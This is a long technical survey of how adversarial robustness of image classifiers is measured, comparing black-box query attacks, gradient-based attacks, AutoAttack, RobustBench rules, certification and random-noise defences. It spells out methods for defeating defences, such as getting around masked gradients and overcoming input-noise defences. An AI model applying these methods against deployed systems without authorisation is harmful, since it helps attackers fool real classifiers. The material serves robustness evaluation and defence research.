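GRAPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the loss from earlier queries and uses the model to choose the next one. The model also estimates the gradient and how uncertain that estimate is. GRAPE first queries five points chosen to reduce this uncertainty. It then makes up to 30 moves, one query each, updating the model after every move.

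GRAPE differs from an earlier method, MPD, in how it picks a direction. MPD picks the direction most likely to lower the loss, however small the reduction. Suppose the model's predicted slope is −2 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and −0.2 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of lowering the loss, so MPD ranks them equally. GRAPE compares the average steepness in the cases where the loss falls, which is 2.05 for the first direction and 0.21 for the second, so it picks the first.

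Against an undefended ResNet-18, GRAPE averaged 341 queries, MPD 1,338 and random search 3,222. Suwandi and Yin count a failed attack as using the full budget of 4,000 queries, so the averages don't favour attacks that fail on hard images. But this cap can make the differences between attacks look smaller than they are. Random search would average about 3,222 if every attempt succeeded after about that many queries, but also if 61% of attempts failed and the rest took 2,000. In the second case, its average without the cap would be higher, and GRAPE's lead larger.

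Some of GRAPE's lead over MPD may come from step size, which both methods scale with the radius. Each GRAPE step is a tenth of the diameter of the permitted box, and each MPD step is a hundredth. GRAPE could therefore go straight from the original image to a corner of the box in 5 steps, while MPD would need 50.

The results also don't show how GRAPE compares with the attacks that testers usually run on CIFAR-10, because its baselines were random search and other Bayesian methods. Square Attack averaged 147 queries on the undefended ResNet-18 of Krone and colleagues, at a radius less than a sixth of GRAPE's. The networks and images were different, but a larger radius should make an attack easier, so GRAPE's 341 queries are not evidence of an advance on Square Attack, and they are even less informative about robustness at 8/255.

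### Accuracy against the radius

A curve can also show how accuracy changes with the radius. The true robust accuracy never rises as the radius grows, because a larger radius allows every image that a smaller one allows. The measured accuracy can rise if the tester runs a separate attack at each radius, since an attack may find a fooling image at a radius of six levels and miss one at eight. The tester can avoid this error by reusing the six-level image at eight levels.

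Attacks that minimise distance, such as HopSkipJump, give the whole curve from one run, but NES, SPSA and NATTACK work at a fixed radius. For these, Dong and colleagues ran a binary search on each image, trying a smaller radius after a success and a larger one after a failure, with up to 20,000 queries per attempt. According to the separate appendix to their benchmark, NES and SPSA used 100 pairs of queries per step, which limited each of their attempts to 100 steps.

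The published numbers give three points on each curve. One is the ordinary accuracy, at a radius of zero. Another is the accuracy at 8/255. The third comes from the median of the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded. Half of the images have fallen by then, so the median is the radius at which accuracy reaches 50%. These are the results for a network with standard adversarial training and one trained with TRADES:

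| Training | Attack | Accuracy at 0 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Radius at 50% accuracy | In colour levels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard adversarial | NES | 87.3% | 65.5% | 0.048 | 12.2 |
| Standard adversarial | SPSA | 87.3% | 61.1% | 0.042 | 10.7 |
| Standard adversarial | NATTACK | 87.3% | 48.6% | 0.030 | 7.7 |
| TRADES | NES | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0.055 | 14.0 |
| TRADES | SPSA | 84.9% | 64.9% | 0.049 | 12.5 |
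| TRADES | NATTACK | 84.9% | 55.8% | 0.037 | 9.4 |

Under NATTACK, the standard network loses about 37 points of accuracy as the radius grows from 0 to 7.7 levels, or nearly 5 points per level. Using a radius of seven levels instead of eight could therefore change its measured accuracy by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries in a ranking. Using 0.031 instead of 8/255 would change it by about half a point.

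Two attacks can need radii several colour levels apart to cause the same drop in accuracy. NATTACK reduces the standard network's accuracy to 50% at a radius of 7.7 levels, while NES needs 12.2. A tester who used NES at 12/255 would therefore get about the same accuracy as one who used NATTACK at 8/255.

Which of the two networks is more accurate also depends on the radius. On unaltered images, the standard network is more accurate by 2.4 points. At 8/255, the TRADES network is more accurate under all three score-based attacks, by 1.2 points with NES, 3.8 with SPSA and 7.2 with NATTACK. The accuracy curves must therefore cross between zero and 8/255.

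Dong and colleagues found another reversal at larger radii, using gradient-based attacks. The TRADES network was ahead at 0.05 but behind at 0.15, which is 38 colour levels. This is almost five times the radius either network was trained to resist, so the reversal is little evidence of which network is better at 8/255. It does show that a lead at one radius may not hold at another. The order could also change at a different radius under a black-box attack, because such an attack misses more of the images that fool a network.

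### Do the rankings change on CIFAR-10?

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that researchers should rank defences by whole curves of robustness across radii because a ranking at one radius is unstable. They ran a pool of gradient-based attacks that minimise distance and kept the smallest distance found for each image. They then looked for smaller sets of attacks that gave nearly the same curve with a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries. Their queries include backward passes, which compute gradients, so these budgets are not comparable with black-box ones.

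Most of the evidence for reversals that Scionis and colleagues report comes from settings other than l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. With Euclidean distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the radius changed. With the l-infinity constraint, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places. They also show two pairs of curves that cross beyond the standard radius. The CIFAR-10 pair uses Euclidean distance, and they describe the ImageNet pair as the only l-infinity case they observed.

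However, their tables imply that some l-infinity curves on CIFAR-10 also cross. At 8/255, a classifier by Gowal and colleagues has an accuracy of 66.7%, and one by Cui and colleagues has 67.9%. Scionis and colleagues also score each classifier by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best classifier on every image. Gowal's classifier scores 87.7% and Cui's scores 83.8%. Since Gowal's curve is lower at 8/255 but has the larger area under it, it must be higher somewhere else, so the two curves must cross.

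The areas don't show where the curves cross. If they cross below 8/255, that is consistent with the statement that the ImageNet pair was the only case beyond the standard radius. The gap at 8/255 is also small, 12 images out of 1,000. The tables are therefore good evidence that the top few places on CIFAR-10 depend on the radius, but the lower half of the ranking is nearly the same by either measure.

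The query budget mattered far less in these tests. Tripling it from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 by at most 0.3 points. But these attacks compute gradients. A black-box attack has to spend queries to get the same information, so its results may still be changing at budgets of this size.

Scionis and colleagues suggest saving work by rejecting a defence that measures worse before using the full query budget. Suppose a tester has evaluated an old defence with 12,000 queries and a new one with only 4,000. If the new defence's curve is already lower at every radius, the tester can reject it, because more queries cannot raise the curve. The same reasoning applies to a black-box attack if the extra queries continue the same run. But the old defence's measured accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so a better attack could still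 show that it is the weaker of the two.

### Changing both at once

The budget and the radius interact, because fooling images are harder to find when the permitted changes are smaller. Measuring this on CIFAR-10 requires results that vary both. The median distances that Chen and colleagues report for label-only attacks do so, because each median is the radius at which the attack would succeed on half of the images. Here are their ResNet medians in colour levels, alongside those for a second undefended network, a DenseNet:

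| Attack | Network | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HopSkipJump | ResNet | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| HopSkipJump | DenseNet | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | ResNet | 34.2 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | DenseNet | 33.2 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Boundary Attack | ResNet | 32.4 | 26.8 | 4.8 |
| Boundary Attack | DenseNet | 29.1 | 24.2 | 4.3 |

Every entry in this table corresponds to a success rate of 50%. On the ResNet, untargeted HopSkipJump reaches that rate with 1,000 queries at a radius of about six levels, or with 20,000 queries at a radius of just over one level. A success rate reported without the query budget and the radius is therefore weak evidence about the classifier's robustness.

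The effect of a smaller radius depends on the query budget. With 5,000 queries, targeted HopSkipJump succeeds on more than half of the ResNet's images at 8/255 but on fewer than half at 4/255. With 20,000 queries, it succeeds on more than half at both radii. A tester who used only 5,000 queries might wrongly conclude that most images are robust at 4/255, because the attack had not finished.

At a fixed budget, small differences in radius also matter. After 1,000 queries, untargeted HopSkipJump succeeds on half of the ResNet's images at a radius of 5.9 levels and on about 70% at 8. Its success rate rises by roughly 10 percentage points per level, about twice as fast as accuracy falls under NATTACK on the adversarially trained network.

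Similar measurements would be more useful on defended networks, where neither success rate nor accuracy is close to its limit. On those networks, Dong and colleagues vary the radius with the query limit fixed at 20,000, and vary the query limit with the radius fixed at 8/255. Their results therefore don't show whether an attacker would gain more from increasing the radius by four colour levels or from making four times as many queries.

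On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack at two radii against three undefended networks, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The larger radius was 0.05, or 12.75 levels, and the smaller was 4/255. The means below cover only successful attacks:

| ImageNet network | Failures at 0.05 | Mean queries at 0.05 | Failures at 4/255 | Mean queries at 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16-BN | 0.0% | 31 | 0.5% | 424 |
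| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 0.3% | 652 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 5.4% | 1,013 |

Reducing the radius by a factor of 3.2 multiplied the mean number of queries by between 5 and 14. The failure rates changed little on two of the networks, so the success rate alone would not have shown most of the added difficulty. On Inception-v3, the means understate the change because they exclude failed attacks. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the ratio from 5.1 to about 6.6.

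A smaller radius can therefore raise the measured accuracy in two ways. Some images no longer have a version within the radius that fools the classifier, which is a real gain in robustness. Others still have one, but the attack runs out of queries before finding it. The curve of accuracy against queries helps to tell these apart. If accuracy is still falling when the budget runs out, the attack was probably not finished, and the tester should extend it. If the curve has been flat for thousands of queries, the remaining images may be robust, or the search may be stuck. Further queries would then be better used on restarts or a different attack.

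## How do black-box results compare with those of gradient-based attacks?

A tester whose black-box attack has stopped making progress can try a gradient-based one if the weights are available. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, this usually causes several hundred more of the 10,000 test images to be misclassified. Sometimes the black-box attack succeeds on more images, which shows that the gradient-based test was poor.

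### Why the weights can only help

Someone with the weights can run Square Attack or NATTACK on their own copy of the classifier, as well as computing gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore describe black-box access as a strict subset of white-box access. For the best attack of each kind,

accuracy left by the best attack with the weights ≤ accuracy left by the best attack without them

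A gradient-based attack can miss adversarial images that a black-box attack finds. An attacker with the model's weights could also find and submit those images, so in such cases the gradient-based test overestimates the model's accuracy under attack.

This is why Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence against attackers who know how it works. A defence that withstands them also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse doesn't hold. They let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries, like an encryption key.

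The usual gradient-based attack is the basic iterative method (BIM). It repeats one update:

x ← clip(x + α sign(gradient of J at x))

J is a loss the attacker wants to raise, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Clipping keeps the image within the radius, as in NES. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point. Each step takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

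### How gradients become useless

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking, where adversarial images still exist but gradients are useless for finding them. They also give an attack that overcomes each of the three.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a classifier first rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the computed gradient is zero. The attacker can run the classifier normally on the forward pass and replace the rounding with a smooth function on the backward pass. A rounded value is close to the original, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial image.

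Stochastic gradients come from defences that use fresh randomness on each run. A gradient from one run may point the wrong way, so the attacker averages over many runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from defences that feed a network's output back into it many times. The gradient is then a product of many factors, and fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, while fifty factors of 2 multiply to about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

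Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed to be robust against attackers who have the model's weights, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven used CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues saw no sign that it masked gradients.

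Masking can also happen by accident, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show with the cross-entropy loss. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability. Then

gradient of J = −(1 − p_y) × gradient of z_y + the sum over the other classes of pᵢ × gradient of zᵢ

Suppose the true class's logit is 200 higher than any other. The other probabilities are then about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and BIM leaves the image unchanged. Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted labels, but it narrows the gap to 2 and makes the gradient usable again.

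Croce and Hein tested the effect of rescaling the logits of a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Before rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

### Warning signs, and how far to trust them

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

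- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling within the radius finds adversarial images that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.

Some developers skip such checks because they misunderstand their purpose. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre after fixing one line of its code. It found that Sabre's evaluation lacked several checks, including a gradient-free attack, a label-only attack and random noise of the permitted size. Sabre's developers replied that gradient-free and label-only attacks were outside their threat model, which covered only gradient-based attackers. But anyone with the weights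 can also run a gradient-free attack, so excluding it weakens the test without making the attacker more realistic.

Passing all five checks doesn't rule out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test for defences that inject noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case. Automated detection looks promising but has had little testing. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that one method detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 64% to 100%.

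### Four defences under the same attacks

Dong and colleagues ran BIM and three score-based attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, with up to 20,000 queries per image. The table gives each classifier's accuracy under each attack. Convex is a network trained to be provably robust at a smaller radius of 2/255. ADP is an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions.

| Defence | No attack | BIM | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
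|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 34.3% | 44.0% | 39.7% | 33.1% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.4% |

The standard adversarially trained network is an example of a model whose gradients are useful to an attacker. BIM, a gradient-based attack, leaves the lowest accuracy. Accuracy is within 0.3 points of that under NATTACK, but 17 points higher under NES and 13 points higher under SPSA. The choice of black-box attack therefore affects the result far more here than switching from NATTACK to BIM.

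The near agreement between BIM and NATTACK does not show that either is close to the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested Mądry and colleagues' network, whose ordinary accuracy of 87.14% is almost the same as that of the network Dong and colleagues used. Stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to 44.04%. If the two networks are the same, BIM and NATTACK both overestimated its robust accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

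On TRADES and Convex, NATTACK does better than BIM by about one percentage point, or 100 images. BIM clearly missed some adversarial examples, but gradient masking isn't needed to explain such a small gap, since BIM might have found them with a better loss or step size. On Convex, DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, reduced accuracy to 32.9%, slightly lower than NATTACK did.

The result for ADP is much more serious because NATTACK breaks nearly 1,000 more images than BIM. ADP's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 2.4%, and the 12.2% measured with BIM is mostly due to the weakness of that attack. NES, which estimates local slopes, does about as well as BIM, while NATTACK, which averages the loss over a wider region, does much better. This would fit a jagged loss whose local slopes are a poor guide for an attack. But Dong and colleagues used the same attack settings for every defence,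 so poor tuning of BIM could be part of the reason for the gap.

Other checks would not have revealed the problem with ADP. A one-step gradient attack left accuracy at 56.0%, much higher than BIM did, so the first warning sign was absent. Adversarial images made on a surrogate model left accuracy between 70.4% and 73.4%, and a tester who used only these images as the black-box check would have concluded that the gradient-based test was sound.

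*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) proposes a defence and finds that the defended model is more accurate under black-box attacks than under gradient-based ones. The paper takes this as confirmation that the defence doesn't mask gradients, but a weak black-box attack would give the same result even if the defence did mask them. The paper's tests with Square Attack are better evidence. Square Attack was less effective than PGD with 500 steps on most of the CIFAR-10 defences compared, but more effective on MNIST.

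### When a gradient-based attack needs more attempts

The logit-squeezing classifier described earlier shows that a warning from a black-box attack can lead to a better gradient-based test. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it at 16/255, along with a similar defence, clean logit pairing. The black-box attacks had a single run on each image:

| Attack | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing |
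|---|---:|---:|
| PGD, one run | 27.0% | 2.8% |
| Bandits | 27.7% | 14.3% |
| SignHunter | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| Square Attack | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Square Attack reduced the logit-squeezing classifier's accuracy to 7.2%, so the 27.0% measured with one PGD run was far too high. The gradients were still of some use, because PGD with 100 random starting points reduced accuracy further than Square Attack did. When a black-box attack outperforms a gradient-based one, the tester should therefore improve the gradient-based attack and run it again, because the black-box figure may still be several points too high.

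The Bandits result on the first classifier, 27.7%, gave almost no warning. Bandits estimates gradients from queries, so it can get stuck on the same loss surfaces as PGD. For this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues recommend attacks that work on a different principle. In this test, the two attacks that search for signs or squares without estimating gradients were much more informative.

### AutoAttack's four parts

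AutoAttack combines attacks so that testers don't have to tune one for each defence. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance:

1. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy loss over 100 steps, using a form of PGD that chooses its own step size.
2. Targeted APGD takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.
3. Targeted FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that reaches each of the nine classes.
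4. Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries.

Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so the targeted attacks try all nine. The four attacks run in this order, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail to break it.

APGD takes large steps at first to explore the permitted box, then smaller ones to refine the result. The initial step size is 2ε, which is 16 colour levels when ε is 8/255. In a 100-step run, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the highest loss found hasn't increased since. After halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

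The scale-free loss divides the usual margin by another difference between logits. In its untargeted form, it is

DLR = −(z_y − the highest other logit) ÷ (the highest logit − the third-highest logit)

For logits of 10, 8 and 3, with the true class first, the loss is −2/7, or about −0.29. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this value, so very large logits can't make the loss go flat. On the Atzmon network, robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE and 41.16% under targeted APGD.

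Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic classifiers from published papers, on several datasets. For all but one, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

### How much does Square Attack add?

Square Attack adds almost nothing to the total on well-defended networks. The table shows the five most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested at a radius of 8/255, and two others for comparison. It names each classifier after its developers. Croce and Hein tested Xiao's classifier at 0.031 instead.

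| Classifier | Best gradient-based part | Square Attack alone | All four | Most images Square Attack can have added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carmon | 59.54% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 1 |
| Alayrac | 56.27% | 66.37% | 56.03% | 24 |
| Hendrycks | 54.94% | 61.99% | 54.92% | 2 |
| Rice | 53.43% | 61.37% | 53.42% | 1 |
| Qin | 52.85% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 1 |
| Mądry | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 24 |
| Xiao | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 1,384 |

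The last column gives the number of images, out of 10,000, that the four attacks together broke but the best gradient-based attack alone did not. This is an upper limit on the number that only the black-box attack broke, because the other two gradient-based attacks may have broken some of them.

Square Attack alone left the top five classifiers with accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than the full set of attacks did. On Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy was 44.75% after 100 steps of APGD-CE and 53.10% after 5,000 queries of Square Attack. Access to the weights therefore let the attack break many more images with much less effort. A larger query budget would narrow the gap, but nearly every image that Square Attack broke on the top classifiers was also broken by a gradient-based attack.

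Square Attack is more useful for detecting when a gradient-based attack has overestimated a classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein give separate results for 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 classifiers under the l-infinity constraint. For nine of them, APGD-CE gave a robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points higher than the full AutoAttack did. Square Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD-CE on seven of these nine and on none of the other 19.

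The comparison did not help detect the problem in the remaining two cases. On a classifier by Kim and Wang, APGD-CE left 56.64% accuracy and Square Attack left 61.30%, so the gradient-based attack was stronger, as is normal. But the full set of attacks left only 34.22%, which means both attacks had greatly overestimated robustness. When a black-box attack does worse than a gradient-based one, that is only weak evidence that the gradient-based test is reliable, although a black-box attack that does better is strong evidence that the test is flawed.

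### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its ranking and assumes that the attacker has the weights. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence because standard attacks often fail on them without any real gain in robustness:

- classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round their inputs
- classifiers that use randomness when they make a prediction
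- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before giving an answer

Croce and colleagues considered using black-box attacks to test the first kind of excluded defence, but note that these do not perform as well as gradient-based attacks. Approximate gradients can help, but the tester has to design them for each defence. The exclusions make the ranking more reliable but narrower, since it doesn't measure how robust the excluded defences are. Croce and colleagues say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for them.

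A new leaderboard entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model. Croce and colleagues temporarily accept a result without the model if the model's developers have run AutoAttack themselves, but mark it as unverified. The leaderboard shows both the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once cut the accuracy of Xiao's classifier from 18.50% to 7.40%, so even the full AutoAttack result had been more than 11 points too high. Because of this classifier, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reach. In 2021, Xiao's was the only one of the 63 entries on the CIFAR-10 l-infinity leaderboard that triggered the warning. For each of the others, Square Attack added at most 20 errors on the 10,000 test images.

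The highest robust accuracy on that leaderboard has risen slowly, from 66.56% in 2021 to 73.71% now. The 2021 leader had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23%. Lists on other sites can be out of date. For example, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page still shows 71.1% as the top result.

The extra attacks now affect the results of top-ranked models more than they used to. In 2021, they lowered the leading model's AutoAttack figure by only 0.02 points. For MeanSparse, which Bunzel ranked first, they lower it by 2.18 points, enough to move it out of first place.

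### Attacks written for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs after studying a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the most important part of any evaluation. Existing attacks and their default settings come from work on earlier defences, so a new defence may defeat them by accident. The tester should find out why the standard attacks fail, then change the loss, the gradient or the search accordingly. Even adaptive attacks can miss weaknesses, and Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others that broke several defences whose developers had already tried them.

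One alternative is to automate the choice of attacks. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) build a set by repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They built one set for l-infinity attacks and one for Euclidean attacks, using a CIFAR-10 network for each. They then tested 45 leading RobustBench defences across three datasets. For 29 of them, the new sets found a lower accuracy than previously reported, so AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks had often missed adversarial examples. The new sets weren't adaptive in Carlini and colleagues' sense, however, because they stayed the same for every defence.

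Scionis and colleagues (2026) point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it comes to the worst case. They estimated this by comparing how much AutoAttack and their whole pool of attacks each lower the curve of accuracy against radius. On eight CIFAR-10 defences not used to choose their attacks, AutoAttack achieved between 99.00% and 99.65% of the pool's reduction under the l-infinity constraint. Their own 12,000-query sets achieved between 99.62% and 99.87%, doing slightly better than AutoAttack on seven of the eight. However, every attack in the pool uses gradients, so a defence that made them all miss adversarial examples would still look robust by this measure.

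AI agents may make adaptive attacks much easier to produce. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences without human help, which requires them to implement an attack that works on each one. The paper describes this as work that would amount to research-quality results, and as hard but not intractable for the models of March 2025. Models have improved so much since then that this judgement is a poor guide to what agents can do now. If agents can do this work reliably, a leaderboard could give every entry its own adaptive attack without waiting for a researcher to write one.

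### What a proof adds

Stronger attacks can only lower the upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images proven robust, gives a lower bound.

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to get such a proof. It starts with the range each colour value may take and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, and each may change by 0.03. The unit's value is normally 0.6 and can change by at most 0.03 × (2 + 1) = 0.09, so it lies between 0.51 and 0.69. The last layer gives a lower limit on the true class's logit minus each of the other nine logits. If all nine limits are above zero, the image is certified.

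The limits can be much too wide because the method does not track how units depend on one another. Suppose two units both copy a, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the method allows anything from −0.06 to 0.06. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so a verifier often fails to certify an image that is robust. Developers can reduce it by training the network to keep its ranges narrow, but this usually lowers ordinary accuracy.

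A classifier's certified accuracy can be close to its accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a radius of 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. For the small CIFAR-10 network described earlier, the two figures are even closer at 8/255, at 32.24% and 32.64%. RobustBench admits such networks to its ranking, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

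The attacks show that the leading classifier's true robust accuracy is at most 73.71%. Without a certificate, the only guaranteed lower bound is zero, so the leader could in principle be less robust than the small network. But all the attacks would have to have missed adversarial versions of more than 4,100 of the 10,000 test images, which seems very unlikely because the larger sets of attacks have added little to AutoAttack's results on similar classifiers.

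## Can a classifier resist black-box attacks without being robust?

A black-box attack can fail even when many adversarial images exist, because the attacker learns too little from the classifier's outputs. Some defences are designed to make adversarial images harder to find without removing them, much as gradient masking does against gradient-based attacks. A defender can add random noise to the input or the model, alter the returned scores without changing the predicted label, or watch for long runs of similar queries.

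### Noise in the model

Random self-ensemble injects random noise into a network and averages the predictions over many noisy runs. Because the noise is fresh each time, the answers to the same image vary a little. Dong and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with up to 20,000 queries per image for the score-based attacks. Here are the accuracies it kept, beside those of the network with standard adversarial training:

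| Attack | Standard adversarial training | Random self-ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| NES | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| SPSA | 61.1% | 78.7% |
| NATTACK | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Best of four surrogate attacks | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| BIM (gradient-based) | 48.3% | 23.5% |

A tester who used only NES would rank random self-ensemble 14 points above adversarial training, but under BIM it scores 25 points below. Dong and colleagues adapted BIM to the randomness by following the gradient averaged over the noise, so this attack came much closer to the worst case. NES needed a radius of 0.293, or 75 colour levels, to fool the noisy network on half of the images, while BIM needed fewer than five levels.

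The surrogate attacks used images made on another defended network, without using the target's outputs, so the noise could not affect how the images were made. These attacks left accuracy about 20 points lower than NES did with 20,000 queries.

Dong and colleagues believe that the random predictions make the gradient estimates of NES and SPSA useless. JPEG compression, which distorts a given input the same way every time, did not protect a CIFAR-10 network, and NES cut its accuracy to 2.1%. On ImageNet, JPEG compression did raise accuracy under score-based attacks. Noise probably affects NATTACK less because its samples lie further apart, so their losses differ by more.

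### How noise drowns a small difference

Qin, Fan and colleagues studied a simpler version, called RND, in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021). RND adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation ν to every colour value of each submitted image, then classifies the result once.

The earlier pair of NES queries had margins of 0.3206 and 0.3196, a difference of 0.001. If the loss is close to linear, RND shifts each margin by a random amount with standard deviation ν|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. With ν = 0.02 (about five colour levels) and |g| = 0.5, this standard deviation is 0.01. The difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014, which is 14 times the difference the attacker wants to measure. The attacker would get even the sign of that difference right only 53% of the time.

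Repeating a query and averaging the answers reduces the noise, but only by a factor of the square root of the number of repeats. To bring the noise down to 0.001, the same size as the signal, the attacker has to query each of the two images 200 times. A single step that uses fifty directions would then take 20,000 queries.

NES makes better use of the same queries by trying new directions, because the errors in different directions partly cancel. With noise, the earlier formula for the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient becomes

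cosine ≈ √(n/(n + 1 + d(1 + r²))), where r² = ν²/(2σ²)

Here n is the number of pairs, d is 3,072 and σ is the size of the attacker's test changes. At ν = 0.02 and σ = 0.001, r² is 200. Fifty pairs then give a cosine of 0.009 instead of 0.127, and about three in ten estimates point uphill. Raising the cosine back to 0.127 takes about 10,050 pairs, or 20,100 queries. Using 20,000 queries on fifty directions, with 200 repeats each, would raise it only to 0.09.

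The length of the gradient cancels out of r², which depends only on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's test changes. Qin and colleagues identify the same ratio in their theoretical analysis. The attacker can therefore weaken the defence by making larger test changes. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.01 cuts r² from 200 to 2, and the defence then multiplies the number of queries by 3 instead of 201. When Qin and colleagues set both the noise and the test changes to 0.01, NES almost never failed.

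*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that a little input noise neutralised most of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with little loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues object that such work overestimates the protection small noise gives, because an attacker can make larger test changes to the image.

Attackers can use larger test changes and defenders can add more noise, but both approaches have limits. Larger test changes make the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate because the loss is curved. In the ImageNet tests by Qin and colleagues, increasing the changes from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. Larger noise makes the classifier less accurate for all users, so Qin and colleagues also fine-tune it on noisy images to help it tolerate more.

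Their theorem supports the defence less than it seems to. It gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries, and this bound grows with the square of (ν/σ + 0.71). *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) points out that a defender needs a lower bound. An upper bound gives a number of queries that is enough for the attacker, but a cleverer attacker may need far fewer.

### Why noise reorders the attacks

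The public leaderboard of Zheng and colleagues has a column for RND on CIFAR-10. Against an undefended ResNet-50, all five score-based attacks below succeed on more than 98% of images. With RND they spread out:

| Attack | Output used | Success rate against RND | Mean queries |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| NES | Scores | 94.2% | 844 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 81.2% | 735 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 77.4% | 934 |
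| Bandits | Scores | 52.3% | 214 |
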